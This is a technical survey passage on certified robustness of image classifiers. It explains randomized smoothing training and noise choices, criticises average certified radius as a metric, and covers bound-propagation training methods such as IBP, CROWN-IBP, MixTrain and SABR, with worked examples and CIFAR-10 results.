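Any network can serve as the base, but one trained only on clean images gives poor certificates because it often misclassifies noisy ones. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about $0.25 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 13.9$, which is 32 times the radius that *HYDRA* certifies.

The simplest remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to each training image and keeps the correct label. *HYDRA* used an alternative called stability training for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Writing $F(x)$ for the network's class probabilities and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, it minimises

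$$\ell\big(F(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(F(x), F(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the clean image, and the second penalises a change in the answer when noise is added. This resembles the TRADES loss, with random noise in place of the attack.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, Gaussian augmentation reached 42.2% certified accuracy, stability training 43.3%, and their own method 57.6%. Their method keeps Gaussian augmentation and adds a penalty when the prediction for one noisy copy differs from the average over noisy copies. They attribute stability training's lower score to the fact that it trains the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images, whereas the smoothed classifier uses only noisy ones.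 *HYDRA*'s smoothing results may therefore understate what smoothing can achieve, although they still allow a fair comparison between pruning methods that share the same training.

A third approach uses attacks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found that standard adversarial training of the base network was not enough, because it prepares the network for attacks on single images and not for a vote over noisy ones. They attacked the smoothed classifier instead. Since a majority vote has no useful gradient, they replaced it with the average probability of the correct class over $m$ noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the change within an l2 budget that maximises

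$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_y(x' + \varepsilon_i)\right)$$

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of ten noisy copies. One attack lowers this to 0.000001 on one copy and leaves the other nine alone. Another lowers it to 0.4 on all ten. The average of the ten logarithmic losses is 1.48 for the first attack and 0.92 for the second, so an attacker maximising that average would choose the first, which takes only one of the ten votes from the correct class. The formula above averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm and gives 0.21 and 0.92, so an attacker maximising it would choose the second, which threatens the majority. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that maximise the average of the logarithmic losses and found them ineffective.

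Training then adds noise to the attacked image and adjusts the weights as usual. Salman and colleagues compared their best CIFAR-10 model at each radius with the best from Cohen and colleagues:

| l2 radius | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Pre-training on ImageNet and adding the unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 to 81%, but made little difference at radii of 1.0 and above. The certification procedure was the same throughout, so a weak training attack would produce a worse base network and smaller radii, but not false guarantees. This is an advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which relies on the same kind of attack both to train the network and to provide evidence that it is robust.

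Recent systems often avoid training on noise by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to clean each noisy copy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes this "denoised smoothing" as the state of the art at small radii. Its CIFAR-10 version has a base network of about 137 million parameters, against 15.3 million for *HYDRA*'s VGG-16, so the best certificates currently come from networks that are much harder to fit on a small device.

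### How much noise to add

The radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is proportional to $\sigma$ if $p_A$ stays the same, so a given radius requires a lower $p_A$ when there is more noise. To certify *HYDRA*'s radius of 0.43, the network must give the same answer on 95.8% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, 81% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 67% at $\sigma = 1$. But more noise also hides more of the image, which lowers $p_A$ and eventually changes the majority answer.

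Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, measured the result on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with Gaussian augmentation. Each column gives the certified accuracy at one radius:

| $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

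The column for radius 0 is essentially the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 30 percentage points but allows certificates at radii that could not be certified with $\sigma = 0.25$.

Adding more noise eventually stops helping, even for certifying large radii. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes this to the shape of the decision regions, the sets of inputs that the base network assigns to each class. If a class occupies a narrow region, heavy noise moves most copies of an input outside it, and the class loses the vote even at points well inside the region. In that paper's experiments, the average certified radius grew with $\sigma$ until $\sigma$ reached a value between 0.5 and 1.0, then fell. The best $\sigma$ also depends on image resolution. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more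 noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, so a setting chosen for 32×32 images may be too low for ImageNet.

### The trouble with average certified radius

Tables of certified accuracies are hard to rank, so many papers reduce them to a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR.

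Their first objection is that a useless classifier can score very well. Take a dataset with two equally common classes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images and unanimous on all of them. Another returns the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their ACRs depend on the number of samples used for certification:

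| Samples per image | Always the same class | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 samples, the useless classifier always has the larger radius. Its radius keeps growing with the number of samples because $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1, whereas the other classifier's radius levels off at 1.28.

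The second objection is that real training methods can raise ACR by favouring easy images. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, and progress on a hard image adds nothing until $p_A$ passes one half. Sun and colleagues found that five methods with a higher ACR than Gaussian augmentation all had a lower $p_A$ on hard CIFAR-10 images. They then deliberately exploited this bias by discarding hard images during training, showing the network easy ones more often, and searching for noise that still fooled it on those. This achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 23.7% to 38.9%, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 68.7% to 59.3%.

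Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the methods behind a higher ACR bring real gains at large radii, but the average doesn't show which inputs do worse as a result. Of ten papers in their survey that claimed the best results with a customised model, seven relied on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of $p_A$ when the number of samples varies.

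*HYDRA* avoids this problem because it reports certified accuracy at a fixed radius. But a single threshold treats an image with 97% agreement the same as one with 100%, so pruning could remove most of the margin above the threshold before the reported figure changed.

### Letting the noise vary between images

Some images keep their majority under heavy noise and others lose it under light noise, so a single $\sigma$ is a compromise. Choosing the best $\sigma$ for each image would break the guarantee, because the theorem assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same when an attacker changes the image, and the change could alter the choice of $\sigma$. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) argued that input-dependent noise would eventually suffer from the curse of dimensionality, becoming less useful as the number of pixels grew.

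Sun, Mao and Vechev got around this problem by certifying the choice of $\sigma$ as well. The noise level only has to be constant within the region that the certificate covers. Inside that region, the classifier is identical to one with a fixed $\sigma$, so the original theorem applies. They proved this and checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

The system runs two smoothed classifiers in sequence. The first uses a vote over noisy copies of the image to choose $\sigma$ from a list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This choice has its own certified radius $R_\sigma$, within which it cannot change. The second classifies the image using the chosen $\sigma$ and has a certified radius $R_c$. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if $R_\sigma = 0.9$ and $R_c = 0.6$, the prediction is certified up to 0.6. Each vote gets half of the allowed error rate, so the overall chance of a false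 certificate stays at 0.001. The first vote adds about 60% to the running time.

The first classifier's training targets are the certified radii of each training image at every $\sigma$ on the list. Because the targets are graded, the classifier loses little by picking a $\sigma$ nearly as good as the best one. The second classifier was then fine-tuned on the noise levels that the first one selects.

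On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 45.3%, from 39.2% for the best earlier method with input-dependent noise, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 76.5% to 70.5%. Fixed noise did better at radius 0.5, where the same kind of base network without fine-tuning reached 57.0% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 49.5% with $\sigma = 0.5$. The advantage of the dual system is that one classifier covers both small and large radii reasonably well. The network with $\sigma = 0.25$ certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, and the one with $\sigma = 0.5$ certifies nothing at 2.0, where the dual system still certifies 6.7%. On this evidence, a well-chosen fixed $\sigma$ is better for a single small budget such as *HYDRA*'s 110/255, and it needs only one network on the device.

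## How do CROWN-IBP and MixTrain train networks that can be verified?

CROWN-IBP and MixTrain are certified training methods that adjust the weights to lower the loss at the output bounds computed by bound propagation. Unlike certificates from randomised smoothing, the resulting certificates apply to the network itself and involve no sampling. The main difficulty is that the bounds are loose.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show where the slack comes from:

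$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1]$$

The true maximum of $y$ is 2. When both neurons are on, $y = 2x_1$, and when only one is on, $y$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$. None of these can exceed 2.

Suppose that $y$ is the score of a wrong class and that the correct class always scores 3.5. The margin is then $3.5 - y$, which never falls below 1.5, so the network is robust on this region. To prove this, a verifier has to show that $y$ stays below 3.5.

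### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron from one layer to the next. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, it is easiest to describe each input's range by its centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$. The output ranges then have

$$\text{centre } W\mu + b, \qquad \text{half-width } |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with all its minus signs removed. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the centre but not in the half-width, because each input might sit at whichever end of its range moves the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the range: $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

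In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1. One hidden neuron has input weights 1 and 1, and the other has 1 and −1, so each neuron's input has centre 0 and half-width 2, a range of −2 to 2. The ReLU turns this into 0 to 2, and adding the two outputs gives 0 to 4. IBP therefore bounds $y$ by 4, twice the true maximum. This bound allows a margin as low as −0.5, so the proof fails.

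Each hidden neuron can reach 2, so its range is exact. The error comes from adding the ranges. One neuron reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the other only when $x_2 = -1$, so no single input makes both reach 2. IBP loses this correlation because it stores a separate range for each neuron. In a deeper network the same thing happens at every layer, starting from ranges that are already too wide.

### Linear relaxation

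A linear relaxation preserves some of the correlation by writing the limits as formulas in the inputs. A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the region is already linear. For an unstable neuron, whose input $z$ has a range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the relaxation places the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

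The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ it is $z/2 + 1$, so

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which IBP could not achieve. The remaining slack comes from bounding each neuron's output with straight lines. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, for example, each neuron outputs 1 but its upper line allows 1.5.

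This bound is tight enough to prove that the example is robust. The last column gives the cross-entropy loss that training would try to reduce:

| Method | Limit on $y$ | Lowest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 2 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP | 4 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

A complete verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting unstable neurons into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. Suppose it splits the first neuron in the example. If that neuron is off, the relaxation already gives a limit of 2. If it is on, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron too, and both resulting cases have a maximum of 2. Three cases are enough here, but the number can grow exponentially, so branch-and-bound is practical only for networks whose training has kept most neurons stable.

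Linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but not always. The version called CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and to 0 otherwise. For a neuron with an input range of −2 to 3, the lower line is therefore $z$ itself, which drops to −2, while IBP correctly gives a lower limit of 0. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that the difference can be very large for networks trained with IBP. One such CIFAR-10 network had 26.7% certified accuracy at a budget of 8/255 with IBP verification, but only 17.3% with CROWN. For an MNIST network at 0.3, the figures were 89.3% and 34.7%. A network trained on one kind of bound may look far less robust under another, so certified accuracies are hard to compare unless we know which verifier produced them.

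### Why loose bounds over-regularise a network

Training on IBP bounds directly pushes the weights towards smaller values, because a layer multiplies the half-width of its inputs by the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights of 0.1 or −0.1, an uncertainty of 0.01 in each input becomes an uncertainty of 0.1, whatever the signs. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured growth of between 10 and 100 times for most such layers. ReLUs reduce the half-width, but unless training specifically targets these bounds, the growth outweighs this reduction and the bounds widen exponentially with depth.

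The optimiser can narrow the bounds by shrinking weights or switching neurons off, which lowers the training loss even if the network was already robust. In the example, halving the four first-layer weights lowers the IBP limit from 4 to 2, which is enough to prove robustness. It also halves the network's response to every input, although the original network had no adversarial examples to remove. In a real classifier, this weaker response makes the classes harder to separate.

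Müller and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained for a perturbation budget of 2/255. On a typical image, 26% of neurons were active after IBP training, compared with 37% after PGD training. IBP bounds could not prove 1.2% of neurons stable in the IBP-trained network, compared with 65.5% in the PGD-trained one. The 65.5% partly reflects how loose IBP bounds are on a PGD-trained network, but the contrast explains why IBP-trained networks are easier to verify.

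However, the weights do not always shrink. Zhang and colleagues tracked the weight norm of one layer in a small MNIST network as the training budget grew to 0.3. Under an earlier linear-relaxation method, the norm stayed level and then fell slightly once the budget passed about 0.2, while certified accuracy got worse. Under CROWN-IBP, the norm kept rising. They conjectured that the earlier method over-regularised the network. That method's bounds are often tighter than IBP's, so loose bounds can't be the whole explanation.

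### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined IBP with linear relaxation because each had problems in training. IBP takes little compute, but its bounds are so loose early on that training with IBP alone frequently diverged. Full linear relaxation gives tighter bounds at that stage, but it needs a separate backward calculation for every hidden neuron, which is too slow for large networks.

CROWN-IBP computes its bounds in two passes:

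1. A forward pass uses IBP to find a range for every hidden neuron.
2. A backward pass starts from the margins between the correct class and each of the others. Each margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. The pass replaces every unstable ReLU in that layer with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative, which gives a lower limit that is linear in the layer before. It repeats this until the limit is a linear function of the pixels.

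A linear function is easy to minimise over an l-infinity budget, since each pixel value moves to whichever end of its range lowers the function. The computationally intensive backward pass runs only for the margins, so a ten-class problem needs nine calculations instead of one for each of thousands of neurons.

In the example, the forward pass gives both hidden neurons a range of −2 to 2. The margin is $3.5 - \mathrm{relu}(z_1) - \mathrm{relu}(z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the hidden neurons' inputs. Both coefficients are negative, so the backward pass uses the upper lines and finds that the margin is at least $1.5 - x_1$, which is at least 0.5. The full linear relaxation gives the same bound because the network has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, IBP's errors would make some of the ranges too wide and the lines looser. If the forward pass had given −4 to 4, the backward pass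 would have bounded $y$ by 5 instead of 3, while IBP alone would have given 8.

Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the bounds:

$$\kappa\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{bound}}\Big((1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $\underline{m}$ contains the lower limits on the margins. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much clean accuracy counts, and $\beta$ sets how much the backward pass contributes. The mixture of the two limits is still a valid lower limit. With $\beta = 0.5$, the example's limits of −0.5 and 0.5 average to 0, which is below the true margin of 1.5.

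Training begins with a few epochs (passes over the training data) on the ordinary loss alone. The budget then grows gradually from zero to its full size. Over the same period, $\beta$ usually falls from 1 to 0, so the tighter bound stabilises early training and the final stage uses pure IBP. In most runs $\kappa$ also falls, from 1 to 0.5 or 0. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues instead kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout, because linear relaxation works better at small budgets. For CIFAR-10 they also trained with a budget 10% larger than the one they used for testing.

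Their results for the largest of three networks, with $\kappa = 0$ throughout, were:

| CIFAR-10 budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 61.5% | 44.8% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| 16/255 | IBP | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.8% | 22.7% |

CROWN-IBP improved both clean and certified accuracy at every budget. These were strong results in 2019, although at 2/255 the best earlier linear-relaxation method was less than 0.1 points behind on certified accuracy. The choice of $\kappa$ had a large effect. At 8/255, reducing it from 1 only as far as 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 46.0% to 54.5% and lowered certified accuracy from 33.1% to 30.5%.

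Zhang and colleagues also trained a range of smaller networks with different schedules to check that their results did not just come from tuning one network well. IBP with $\kappa = 0$ failed to converge on some of these networks when the budget grew quickly. CROWN-IBP did better with every schedule length they tried.

### MixTrain

Wang and colleagues had reduced the computation needed for linear relaxation in a different way a year earlier. They kept the tighter bounds throughout training but computed them for only a few images at a time.

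MixTrain computes its bounds with symbolic linear relaxation, which also produces the parallel linear functions used in the interval attack. In the example, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ lies between $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$, so $y$ lies between $x_1$ and $x_1 + 2$. The upper limit is again 3. The lower limit is −1, which is looser than IBP's 0, but only the upper limit matters when $y$ is the score of a wrong class.

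**Sampling the images.** MixTrain computes the ordinary loss for every image in a training batch, but computes bounds for only $k'$ randomly chosen images. Wang and colleagues call this stochastic robust approximation. With 50,000 training images and batches of 50, choosing $k' = 1$ means bounding 1,000 images per epoch, or 2%. Sampling doesn't affect the soundness of the final certificates, which come from running the verifier on every test image.

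To check that a sample is representative, they computed the verifiable loss (the loss at the bounds) for 1,000 random CIFAR-10 training images and for all 50,000. The two distributions overlapped closely, with most losses between 0 and 2. Sampling theory predicts this. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 1,000 images will typically be within about 0.016 of the average over all 50,000.

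But the network doesn't wait for 1,000 images before it changes. At $k' = 1$, each weight update relies on the bound for a single image, and one image is a very noisy guide to the average. The distributions alone therefore don't show that one image per batch is enough. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same small CIFAR-10 network with different values of $k'$:

| Images bounded per batch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
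|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.1% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 70.7% | 45.4% |

Sampling one image per batch is enough to train a network with substantial certified accuracy. Sampling 20 raises certified accuracy by almost 8 points and lowers clean accuracy only slightly, so a smaller sample saves computation but makes the network somewhat less robust.

Wang and colleagues also found that the ordinary loss and the verifiable loss conflict after the early epochs of training. After 60 epochs of verifiable training, they switched a small CIFAR-10 network to ordinary training, and its ordinary loss fell while its verifiable loss rose. When they reversed the order, verifiable training improved the bounds but reduced clean accuracy.

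MixTrain therefore minimises a weighted sum:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\big(\text{ordinary loss on all images}\big) + \alpha\,\big(\text{verifiable loss on the sampled images}\big)$$

This $\alpha$ corresponds to $1 - \kappa$ in CROWN-IBP and is unrelated to the slope in the relaxation. CROWN-IBP fixes the schedule for $\kappa$ in advance, whereas MixTrain adjusts $\alpha$ after every epoch, raising it by 0.05 if accuracy on a sample of training images is above a chosen target and lowering it by 0.05 otherwise. For CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ starts at 0.5. With a target of 70% and accuracies of 66%, 69% and 72% in the first three epochs, it would go to 0.45, 0.40 and back to 0.45. Wang and colleagues started at 0.8 for MNIST, where high clean accuracy is easy to reach and training can concentrate on the bounds.

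On the small CIFAR-10 network with $k' = 1$, the adaptive rule reached 37.6% certified accuracy, compared with 30.9% for a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5. Clean accuracy was 71.7% and 71.4%, respectively. The gain in certified accuracy is large for such a simple rule, but the comparison covers only one network and one fixed value of $\alpha$.

Wang and colleagues compared the full MixTrain method with the linear-relaxation training they considered state of the art, which bounds every image. With 12 hours of training for each method, MixTrain's larger CIFAR-10 network reached 74.1% clean and 50.2% certified accuracy, against 61.9% and 49.4% for the older method, so the gain was mostly in clean accuracy. Their perturbation budget was 0.0348 on pixel values divided by 0.225, or 2/255 on the usual scale. At that budget, CROWN-IBP's best result has lower clean accuracy (71.5%) but higher certified accuracy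 (54.0%). The networks differ, so these results don't show which method is better.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, MixTrain reached 26.2% clean and 19.4% certified accuracy after 12 hours of training. The older method reached 14.4% and 5.1% in the same time.

### Smaller boxes around adversarial points

In practice, tighter bounds often made training worse. Pure IBP, which has the loosest bounds, consistently produced better networks than methods with tighter ones. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) summarises the usual explanation, which is that tighter bounds make the training loss less smooth and sometimes discontinuous. CROWN's rule for choosing its lower line shows how this can happen. For an input range of −2 to 2, the lower line is 0. If a tiny change in the weights makes the range −2 to 2.01, the lower line becomes $z$ and the lower limit on the neuron's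 output jumps from 0 to −2, and gradient descent copes badly with such jumps.

IBP itself also became easier to use in 2021, when researchers added a better scale for the initial weights, a penalty that controls how many neurons switch off, and batch normalisation (rescaling each neuron's inputs using statistics from the current batch). These changes made long schedules unnecessary, but the over-regularisation remained.

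Müller and colleagues reduced it by applying IBP to a smaller region. Their method, SABR, first runs PGD to find an adversarial point within the budget $\epsilon$. It then draws a box of half-width $\lambda\epsilon$ around that point, moving the box inwards if needed to keep it within the budget, and computes the IBP loss for this box. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes PGD training.

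Suppose the attack in the two-neuron example finds $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $y$ reaches its maximum of 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the box has its centre at (0.9, 0) and a half-width of 0.1. Both hidden neurons have an input range of 0.7 to 1.1, so IBP bounds $y$ by 2.2. This is far closer to the true maximum than a bound of 4, so training needs to shrink the weights much less to make the bound acceptable.

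The loss for a small box is not a true upper bound. If the attack had started at (−1, 0), where both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, it would have stayed there and given a bound on $y$ of 0, well below the true maximum. SABR's training loss is therefore unsound, but it can't produce a false certificate, because a complete verifier checks the whole region around each test image after training. A poor training loss only means that fewer images pass.

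Shrinking the box reduces slack more than proportionally. For example, if a neuron's input has centre −1 and half-width 1.5, the input can reach 0.5 and the output has a half-width of 0.25. If the input's half-width doubles to 3, the input can reach 2 and the output's half-width becomes 1, four times as large. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever neurons are more likely to have negative inputs than positive ones, as they are in trained networks.

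On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for CROWN-IBP. On unmodified images, 36% of its neurons were active, much like in a PGD-trained network, but at most 3.7% were unstable within the budget. SABR also eased the conflict that Wang and colleagues had observed. Müller and colleagues measured how well the gradients of the robust and ordinary losses aligned, where 1 means identical directions, and found 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP.

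These gains depend on a strong verifier. As $\lambda$ fell from 1, the accuracy IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the accuracy branch-and-bound could certify rose at first and fell only when the boxes became very small. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain train networks that can be verified with little computation, whereas networks trained with SABR need more computation to verify after training.

### Mixing the attack loss with the bound loss

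De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether SABR's boxes were essential. They suggested that a good loss mainly needs a single control that moves it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. SABR has this property, and so do three simpler losses that they proposed:

- MTL-IBP averages the losses: $(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{bound}}$.
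- CC-IBP averages the margins in the same proportions, then computes the loss.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives $L_{\text{attack}}^{1-\alpha}\, L_{\text{bound}}^{\alpha}$.

In the example, the attack loss is 0.20 if the attack finds the true worst case, and the IBP loss is 0.97. With $\alpha = 0.5$, MTL-IBP gives 0.59, CC-IBP 0.47 and Exp-IBP 0.44. MTL-IBP closely resembles MixTrain's loss, but it uses the loss on an attacked image instead of the original.

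On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.1% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy, CC-IBP 80.1% and 63.8%, and Exp-IBP 80.6% and 61.7%. All three are close to SABR. The improvement was much larger on the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset, where CC-IBP certified 26.4% of images at 1/255, compared with 22.2% for the best earlier method. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR carefully on TinyImageNet, it performed about as well as their own losses. This supports their view that the formula matters less than being able to choose a point between the two extremes.

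The best $\alpha$ depends heavily on the budget. At 8/255, it was around 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, MTL-IBP did best with $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01. The bound still matters at such a small weight because the network's IBP loss can be many times larger than its attack loss.

Müller and colleagues partly attributed SABR's success to its closer approximation of the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this by running branch-and-bound on 100 held-out images to estimate the worst-case loss much more accurately. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were not the ones whose training loss came closest to this estimate. Their training losses were above the estimate on average at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. A training loss evidently doesn't have to estimate the worst case accurately to work well, which fits the earlier finding that tighter bounds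 can train worse networks.

### Retuning the older methods

Each of these papers compared a carefully tuned new method with published figures for older ones, often obtained with a different verifier. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in a single library, CTBench, using the same seven-layer network, the same complete verifier and a systematic search for good settings. They also corrected batch normalisation errors in earlier code. Some programs computed the attack loss and the ordinary loss with different normalisation statistics, so the two losses effectively came from different networks.

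In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues argued that a single setting can't represent a method, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 automated trials per method and benchmark to find the best available combinations of the two, known as a Pareto front. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2024 column is from CTBench. The 2026 column gives one point from each front, chosen for its higher certified accuracy from the points that Kaulen and colleagues list.

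| Budget | Method | Earlier published result | Retuned 2024 | Retuned 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.9% / 35.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
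| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.3% / 33.4% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.4% / 35.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

At 2/255 the newer methods keep a clear lead, but CROWN-IBP has closed much of the gap. Its certified accuracy is 7 points higher than in 2019 and its clean accuracy 5 points higher. Some of that comes from a better network and a stronger verifier, but CTBench also had a modern network and a complete verifier and still reached only 57.1%. *HYDRA* appeared before any of this retuning, so its CROWN-IBP networks probably started from settings that left room for improvement. A difference of a few points between two pruned networks could easily come from tuning unless both were trained in the same way.

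At 8/255, all four methods now certify about 35% of images. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has stalled at large budgets, where even plain IBP is among the best methods for some balances of clean and certified accuracy. This limit may apply only to ordinary ReLU networks trained with IBP. In the comparison by De Palma and colleagues, SortNet, an architecture designed for l-infinity robustness, certified 40.4% at 8/255 but did worse than the newer methods at 2/255.

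The methods also tend to fail on the same images, which suggests that some images are hard for this whole family of methods. Mao and colleagues used six methods to train MNIST networks for a budget of 0.3, and found 452 of the 10,000 test images that could not be certified for any of the six networks. They would have expected none if the failures had been independent.

Kaulen and colleagues also measured which settings mattered most, and their results support two choices from the original CROWN-IBP paper. The best IBP and CROWN-IBP runs shifted gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound loss, which later work had stopped doing, and they often gave the ordinary loss more weight than before. The final value of $\beta$ should be high at 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255, as Zhang and colleagues had set it in 2019.

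Even the retuned figures are somewhat optimistic, because the settings were chosen using test-set results. This is the usual practice in the field, and Kaulen and colleagues followed it in their main comparison to keep the numbers comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning instead, results were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255. Setting those images aside may also have left less data for training, which would explain part of the drop.

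## How far apart are tested and proved robustness?

On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the best network withstands a strong attack on about 75% of test images, while the best certificates cover about 40%. Part of this gap comes from adversarial examples that attacks miss, and part from robust images that the bounds are too loose to certify. The two figures also come from different networks, because certified training gives up accuracy to make its bounds tight.

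Let $E$, $T$ and $C$ be empirical, true and certified robust accuracy. If network $A$ has the best tested figure and network $B$ the best proved one, the gap is

$$E_A - C_B = \underbrace{(E_A - T_A)}_{\text{attacks that miss}} + \underbrace{(T_A - T_B)}_{\text{accuracy given up}} + \underbrace{(T_B - C_B)}_{\text{loose bounds}}$$

$T$ is unknown, but attacking and verifying the same network traps it between $E$ and $C$.

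### A network with 69.3% tested and 0.0% proved

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.2% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| MixTrain | 73.4% | 62.0% | 51.0% |

They don't give the budget next to these figures, but it is almost certainly 2/255, which they used for certified training. At 8/255, 69.3% would have been far above the 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues reached that year.

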